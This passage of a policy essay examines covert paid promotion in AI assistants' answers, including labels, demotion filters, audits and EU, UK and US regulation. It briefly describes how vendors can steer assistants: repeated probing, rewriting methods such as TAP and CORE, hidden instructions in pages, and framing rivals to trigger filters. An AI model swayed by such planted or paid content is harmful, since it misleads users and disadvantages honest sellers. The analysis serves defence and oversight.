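*Position* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes labelling the answer itself. An assistant would show a notice when a source it had read or cited had a commercial tie to the product. To avoid false alarms, the notice would appear only with clear evidence, such as an affiliate code, a link marked as sponsored or a funding statement in the page's data. Providers would measure how often the notices were right and test how users reacted to them. The paper also recommends that lawmakers extend FTC-style disclosure rules to AI answers.

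Suppose an assistant reads ten pages about boots. Three are honest blogs with affiliate links, two are paid articles with no disclosure, and five are independent. The proposed triggers would label only the three blogs, so their precision would be 100%, but they would miss both paid articles. A user who took a missing label to mean that nobody had paid would be wrong about two of the seven unlabelled pages.

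Labelling only the pages that reveal a commercial tie could put honest publishers at a disadvantage. The paper cites research in which disclosure reduces trust largely regardless of whether the content is true, and it warns that companies which hide their motives can do better than those which advertise openly. Such a label would strengthen the incentive to hide. The paper proposes demoting sources that engage in hidden promotion, but this requires evidence of the commercial tie, which was missing in the first place.

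The triggers would still be useful in the common case where a page discloses its ties but the assistant omits the disclosure. The notice should then describe the ties the page discloses. For an affiliate blog, "This site earns commission on sales" is accurate, but "sponsored by Tarnfell" might not be.

The paper's other main concern is concentration. A model reads only the few pages at the top of its search results, so a small change in ranking can push one page out and bring another in. If millions of people use the same assistant, the change can redirect a great deal of attention at once. To measure this, the researchers asked seven models 30 questions in two wordings each and compared which websites the answers cited:

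distance = 1 − (websites cited in both answers ÷ websites cited in either answer)

If two answers cite five websites each and share one, they cite nine different websites in total and the distance is 1 − 1/9, or 0.89.

| Model | Average distance | Questions where the cited websites changed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.87 | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.69 | 83% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.38 | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 0.13 | 13% |

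These figures are less alarming than they look, because the test can't separate the effect of the wording from ordinary variation. Identical queries can also retrieve quite different sources, and the study doesn't report how much the citations change when someone repeats a question exactly. The test also doesn't show that the recommendations changed.

The result is a reason to worry less about any single paid page. If Gemini cites almost entirely different websites whenever a user rephrases a question, one page can't reach everyone who asks it. A vendor would need pages for many phrasings, which would cost more. A provider could still change its ranking rules for all users at once, but this test didn't measure that danger.

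The paper suggests letting people challenge a recommendation through a panel that explains why the assistant gave it and a button that shows evidence from a separate search. The button seems more useful. The panel would list Tarnfell's magazine article without revealing the payment, but a separate search might find reviewers who prefer Brackwell, provided it excluded copies of the same article.

The paper also recommends regular audits by outsiders, who would ask assistants a fixed set of questions every day for two weeks and then weekly. It estimates that 10,000 queries would cost $50 to $325, depending on the service, so a consumer group could afford them. An audit can show that an assistant has started citing a certain magazine far more often, but it can't measure how much a paid article raised Tarnfell's chances, because the auditor can't remove the article and ask again.

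The paper argues convincingly that better filters will not make these measures unnecessary, because such filters mostly look for false or malicious content, and much commercial promotion is accurate.

### One accurate, unlabelled article

Suppose the article Tarnfell bought in an outdoor magazine is accurate throughout but doesn't mention the fee. An ad-free assistant reads it and tells a user that the magazine recommends Tarnfell for wet ground. The table shows how the law would probably apply if someone could prove the payment.

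| Place | Does the missing label break the law? | Who would answer for it | The assistant's provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Probably, if the article counts as an advertisement | The publisher for the missing label | No clear duty to label, but regulators want source links and cross-checks |
| United States | Probably, because readers would want to know about the payment | Tarnfell, and possibly the agency and the magazine | No clear duty if it doesn't know about the payment |
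| European Union | Yes | Tarnfell and anyone acting for it; the magazine under national law | No duty under the ranking rule, since nobody paid the provider |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Tarnfell and probably its agency | Probably none, since this is not a customer review |

The article's accuracy is no defence in the last three rows, and it makes the Chinese case much less like the two that ended in fines. Everywhere, the case would be about the article, and the user who relied on the assistant's answer would be at most a further victim. Removing the article wouldn't necessarily correct the answer. Chen Bing and Zhu Jiayi note that copies and cached pages can keep false claims in circulation after the original is removed, and the same is true of undisclosed promotion. They propose that the company contact the sites that republished the material, and that the correction be judged by repeated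 tests over time.

Suppose instead that the magazine had printed "paid for by Tarnfell" at the top, and the assistant left that out of its summary. The user would be just as badly informed, but Tarnfell and the magazine would have complied with the law, and the provider would have no clear duty to pass the label on. A provider that wants to keep its users informed could fix this case more easily than the other, because the disclosure is already in the text the model reads.

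In the unlabelled version, it is harder to decide how much a provider should have to find out. If it were liable for every hidden payment behind every page, it would be safest relying on a few large publishers with their own lawyers, and small workshops would disappear from the answers. Chen Bing and Zhu Jiayi reject both full liability for anything an assistant cites and a blanket exemption for neutral technology. They would base responsibility on what each party could control and foresee, what it gained and whether it was at fault. On that basis, Tarnfell and the magazine would bear most of the responsibility because both knew about the fee. The provider's share would grow if it kept presenting the article as an independent review after someone sent it the invoice.

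## Keeping the interventions fair and open to checking

A provider that demotes a paid article protects its users, but it also moves customers from one business to another. It may gain from this even if it sells no advertising. If it earns a fee on purchases through its own shopping feature, demoting sellers' websites gives those sellers a reason to join the feature. If it owns a publishing platform, as Baidu does, a strict filter on other platforms sends more readers to its own. A provider that sells advertising has another motive to filter covert promotion, because businesses that lose those mentions may buy ads from it instead.

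Regulators have found this kind of conflict in web search. The European Commission concluded in its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.7.2026* (2026) that Google Search ranks Alphabet's own services, such as flight booking and comparison shopping, more favourably than competing ones. It fined Google €460 million for this (European Commission, *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). The finding does not cover Google's AI Overviews, according to Rijo's *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (2026).

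In the UK, the CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* forbids Google from considering whether a website's owner has an advertising or other commercial arrangement with it. Google must also judge its own products by the same criteria as everyone else's, except during a trial period of up to six months for new features. The rule covers unpaid results in AI Overviews and AI Mode, and takes effect on 17 December 2026. It applies only to Google's search service, so it does not cover Claude or ChatGPT.

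### Five tests

An intervention should catch commercial steering and spare honest pages. It should be proportionate to the evidence and the harm. It should treat a workshop, a famous brand and the provider's own partner the same way for the same conduct. The seller should be able to appeal to somebody who can reverse the decision. Outsiders with no stake in the result should be able to verify all of this.

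| Test | Removing a page | Demoting it | Labelling it | Warning the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Needs the strongest evidence | Needs good evidence | Needs a documented fact, such as a commission | Can be true without identifying a culprit |
| Proportion | Suits hidden instructions and invented reviewers | Suits copies and borrowed reputation | Suits disclosed ties | Suits weak or disputed evidence |
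| Even-handedness | Hurts sellers with only one page most | Same problem, if the page drops out of reach | Can penalise publishers who disclose | Can put users off unfamiliar brands |
| Appeal | Possible if the seller finds out | Seller may never find out | Anyone can see and dispute the label | Hard, because the warning may name nobody |
| Outside verification | Needs a list of removed pages | Needs the ranking without the filter | Visible in the answer | Visible in the answer |

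Demotion can have the same effect as removal. If an assistant reads only eight pages, it will not read a page that has been moved from sixth place to ninth. Demotion is also harder to detect. Leerssen points out in *An end to shadow banning?* that people can see when their content is removed or their account is suspended, but may not notice a demotion at all. A workshop that loses orders because its page was demoted will probably attribute the drop to something else, such as the season.

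Labels can also have unintended effects if the model reads them. The note about reprints, for example, led Gemini 2.5 Pro to reject true claims. A provider should therefore test how a label affects the model before assuming that the label leaves the decision to the user.

### Google's policy on site reputation abuse

The longest public argument over such an intervention is about Google's policy against site reputation abuse. Google uses this term for publishing third-party content on an established website mainly to exploit the ranking the site earned with its own work. Google announced the policy in March 2024 and began enforcing it that May through manual actions, which are penalties that staff apply after a review.

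Google's *Defending Search users from “Parasite SEO” spam* gives the example of a dubious payday lender that pays a respected website to publish its content. This misleads both readers and ranking systems into treating the lender's content as the respected site's own. Google says that many smaller creators support its policy against this practice, that sites can appeal, and that a German court found the policy reasonable and consistently applied.

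News Media Europe's *Defending news readers from the overreach of Google's anti-spam policy* (2025) argues the publishers' case from the premise that sponsored content pays for journalism. It describes a local newspaper that hosts a brand's article to fund its reporting. This shows that the policy costs publishers money, but it doesn't answer Google's argument, because any effective rule against selling a good ranking will reduce the income from selling it.

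Their complaints about enforcement are stronger. Reeves (2025), in *Submission from Association of Online Publishers (AOP)*, told the CMA that Google had treated publishers with identical practices differently, and that those who wanted to appeal were given an automated button. Kirkwood (2025), in *Breaking Down the EU’s Investigation into Google’s Search Policy*, describes a publisher that Google penalised even after it dropped its outside coupon suppliers and did the work itself. Its voucher traffic never recovered. Thomas Höppner, the complainants' lawyer, alleges that Google launched its own coupon services directly after penalising its rivals.

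These examples come from interested parties, and nobody has published the share of penalised sections that were honest. A low number of complaints wouldn't show that this share is small, because four press associations say in EMMA's *Joint letters* that many media companies keep quiet for fear of retaliation.

According to PPC Land (2026), Google also widened the policy in November 2024 by removing an exception for sponsored sections that the publisher oversaw. A carefully edited buying guide from a commercial partner could then count as abuse if Google decided that its purpose was to exploit the site's ranking.

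The European Commission opened an investigation into Google on 13 November 2025 under the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest search engines to rank websites on fair and non-discriminatory terms. Google changed its policy on 28 August 2026. Under its *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026), manual actions (penalties) stopped affecting searches from the European Economic Area two days later, but they still apply to searches from elsewhere. For searches from the Area, Google may instead separate the sponsored section from the rest of the site, so that over time the section ranks on its own. Site owners can ask Google to reconsider, and eligible ones can then go to mediation, though PPC Land points out that Google hasn't said who is eligible or whether the outcome would bind it.

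Reuters' *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* quotes a Commission spokesman welcoming the "repeal" and promising to monitor the new policy. Google did not say in its post that the case was over. The Commission had aimed to finish by mid-November 2026 but does not appear to have announced a formal closure.

Reactions to the change and to the inquiry differ over who needs protecting. ITIF, an American think tank, warns in *Google’s Spam Policy Change Shows the Costs of DMA Compliance* (2026) that European users may see more spam. The content strategist Lars Lofgren had earlier objected that the Commission was defending large publishers' spam revenue, though there had been no such inquiry when thousands of independent sites lost their traffic because of Google's algorithm changes.

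Separation is more proportionate than demotion. The payday lender's page loses the benefit of the newspaper's reputation but isn't ranked lower than it would be on its own. An assistant could do the same by treating a sponsored section as a separate publisher. This would not catch Tarnfell's magazine article, which ran under a staff writer's name among ordinary reviews rather than in a separate section.

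### Secrecy and the right to object

The CMA's *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026) describes how the UK handled the conflict between keeping ranking rules secret and letting businesses contest them. Some businesses wanted enough detail to understand the main factors behind their ranking, and a few wanted "objective" criteria that outsiders could verify. Google wanted to withhold the signals it relies on and anything that could help people manipulate results. The CMA accepted that Google need not reveal information that could lead to manipulation, and it declined to define "objective". Google must give 30 business days' notice of changes that publishers can act on, and 15 business days' notice of other significant changes that it can explain.

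Secrecy probably protects a filter less than providers hope. A vendor can ask an assistant the same question hundreds of times and see whether its page appears, and the rewriting methods TAP and CORE needed little more than such feedback. A workshop owner is unlikely to run these tests, so a secret rule may handicap honest sellers more than vendors. But publishing the exact threshold would save vendors some work. A reasonable compromise is to publish which conduct is forbidden and what kinds of evidence count, while keeping the signals and thresholds confidential.

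The provider can give the affected seller a fairly specific notice without revealing a threshold. "We demoted this page because most of its text appears on 12 other sites" gives an honest seller something to answer. But such a notice also shows a vendor which accounts the provider has found. The provider could limit this by sending notices in batches and only to businesses that have confirmed their identity.

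The EU's Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, already requires hosting services to give reasons for removing or demoting content, unless it is "deceptive high-volume commercial content". The exemption denies vendors useful feedback, but the service itself first decides whether the exemption applies, so a seller wrongly accused of running a covert campaign could get no explanation. Because the duty applies to hosting services, it may not cover an assistant that filters other people's websites. News organisations have an extra right that a boot workshop lacks. According to the European Parliament, very large platforms must give news organisations reasons and 24 hours to reply before restricting their content.

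A confidential audit can check a rule without making it public. The CMA first proposed an independent audit of Google's ranking processes, which several publishers supported. Google called it unnecessary and offered to audit itself under the CMA's oversight. The CMA dropped the independent audit and will instead review Google's plans and confidential reports, which are due every six months in the first year. It expects to make Google publish a summary, and it can still commission reports from outside experts. A regulator with these powers can see far more than a researcher who sends queries, but the public has to trust the regulator to use them.

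Published totals of reversed demotions can hide how often a provider is wrong. Suppose a provider demotes 10,000 pages, 1,000 of them wrongly. Only 100 of the affected owners notice and appeal, and 80 win. The provider can truthfully report that it reversed 0.8% of its demotions, although 10% were wrong. It would be better to have independent reviewers check a random sample of demotions. A sample of 400 pages could estimate the error rate to within about 3 percentage points.

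The UK's complaint rules also show how a neutral threshold can favour large companies. Google must pass feedback about a change to the CMA if at least 50 different publishers complain within 30 business days. Brands and websites count separately even if one company owns them all, so a media group with 50 titles could reach the threshold by itself, while 30 independent bootmakers could not. Google should answer requests to reconsider a manual action within 14 business days, but that process doesn't cover automatic demotions, and most filters for AI assistants would probably be automatic.

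### When a rival triggers the filter

A filter that penalises promotion gives businesses a way to harm competitors. Brackwell could buy crude posts praising Tarnfell and wait for the assistant to penalise Tarnfell. He et al. raised the same concern about fake reviews on Amazon, and there is evidence that it has happened. In 2018, *The Verge* reported that a seller of rifle scopes had received 16 suspicious five-star reviews overnight, which it blamed on a rival. The seller reported the reviews to Amazon, which suspended him two weeks later for manipulating reviews.

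People also abuse copyright complaints to remove pages from search results. PPC Land reports that in March 2026 Google removed Press Gazette's investigation of the company Clickout Media from its index after a bogus complaint, but later restored it. DesignRush's *SEO Roundup* reports that such complaints involve no identity check and keep a page out of search for at least two weeks. These cases don't show how common sabotage is, or that anyone has yet framed a business to get it filtered out of an AI assistant's answers. Doing so would cost little, judging by the $14 order for PedoSAT.

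The best protection is to discount suspicious pages without penalising the brand they praise. If an assistant treats 13 copied posts about Tarnfell as one source, Brackwell gains almost nothing by ordering them. But if it also demotes Tarnfell's own website, Brackwell can get a competitor dropped from its answers for $14. A provider should therefore have evidence of who paid before it penalises a brand. It also has to protect the original when it groups copies, because a rival could paste an honest review of Tarnfell's boots into a batch of spam.

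A business should also be able to see an accusation made against it. A 2019 EU regulation, which Better Regulation reproduces in part, gives website owners this right. When a search engine demotes or delists a site after a notification from a third party, it must let the owner inspect the notification. In November 2025 the Commission proposed repealing the regulation, but an assistant's provider could adopt the same practice voluntarily.

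### Auditing small sellers against large brands

An audit can test whether a filter wrongly demotes small sellers more often than large brands:

1. The auditor recruits sellers of both kinds who agree to open their marketing records, and chooses one page from each seller whose records show no covert promotion.
2. The provider runs the same shopping questions with the filter on and off, using the same search results.
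3. The auditor counts a page as wrongly demoted if the model would have read it without the filter but doesn't read it with the filter on.

If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates of wrongful demotion and p̄ is their average, the number of honest pages needed in each group is:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a gap that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 0.842 gives the audit an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. Only pages that the model would read if the filter were off count towards n.

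| Large brands wrongly demoted | Small sellers wrongly demoted | Honest pages needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | About 140 |
| 5% | 10% | About 435 |
| 5% | 6% | About 8,200 |
| 0.4% | 0.8% | About 5,900 |

The last row uses the false-positive rate that SCI-Defense achieved on web pages as its baseline. A more accurate filter needs a larger audit because it makes fewer mistakes to compare.

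With 435 pages in each group, auditors might find that the filter wrongly demoted 44 pages from small sellers and 22 from large brands, a gap of 5 percentage points with a margin of error of about 3.5. If the counts were 24 and 22, the gap would not be statistically significant, but the true gap could still be as large as 3 points. The provider should publish that range rather than announce that its filter is fair.

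Using several pages from the same seller would make the audit look more precise than it is. If 87 sellers supplied five pages each, and results from the same seller had a correlation of 0.5, the 435 pages would provide only about as much information as 145 independent pages.

A gap alone doesn't show why small sellers fare worse. The auditor can test for direct favouritism by showing the filter identical text under a workshop's name and web address, then under a famous brand's. If the result changes, the filter is responding to the seller's identity. If it doesn't, the filter may be penalising the style of rewriting tools, which small sellers may use more often. Comparing only pages with similar writing would hide this problem, so the auditor should also report the overall gap.

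### What an ad-free provider could publish

Providers' public statements on commercial influence mostly describe rules. Neither Anthropic's pledge and policies nor DeepSeek's announcement of a GEO filter shows how accurately the provider filters web pages. OpenAI's account of its advertising systems doesn't include measurements of how paid articles affect answers.

Google tells website owners about manual actions and publishes its spam policies. It has also offered the CMA a public version of its internal policy on arranging results fairly, and an explanation of how the policy works in AI Overviews and AI Mode. This could help outsiders understand the rules, but they would need data to check whether Google follows them.

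An ad-free provider could make its promise easier to test by publishing or sharing the following.

| What the provider releases | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|
| A dated list of investors, partners and companies that pay it fees | Whether the assistant recommends a company more often after a deal |
| A dated log of filter changes | Which kinds of seller gained or lost after each change |
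| Demotions by reason and seller size, with errors found in random samples | Whether mistakes fall mainly on small sellers |
| Answers to a fixed set of questions with the filter on and off | Which brands the filter helps |
| Saved evidence behind a sample of answers, for auditors under confidentiality | Whether the filter behaved as the provider described |

The dated list of partners would be cheap to produce, and outsiders could use it without access to the provider's systems. Suppose an assistant names future partners in 20% of relevant answers, and names a matched group of companies without deals equally often. After the deals, the partners' rate rises to 25% while the other group's stays at 20%. An auditor would need about 8,400 answers in total, across both groups and both periods, for an 80% chance of detecting this change. At the prices in the ICML position paper, the queries would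 cost less than $300. The auditor would need more answers if results for the same company are correlated.

Such a rise would justify further inquiry, but it wouldn't prove that the provider had sold influence. A partner's new connector might give the assistant accurate stock and price data, which would be a good reason to recommend the company more often. The provider could test this explanation by rerunning the questions with the connector switched off.
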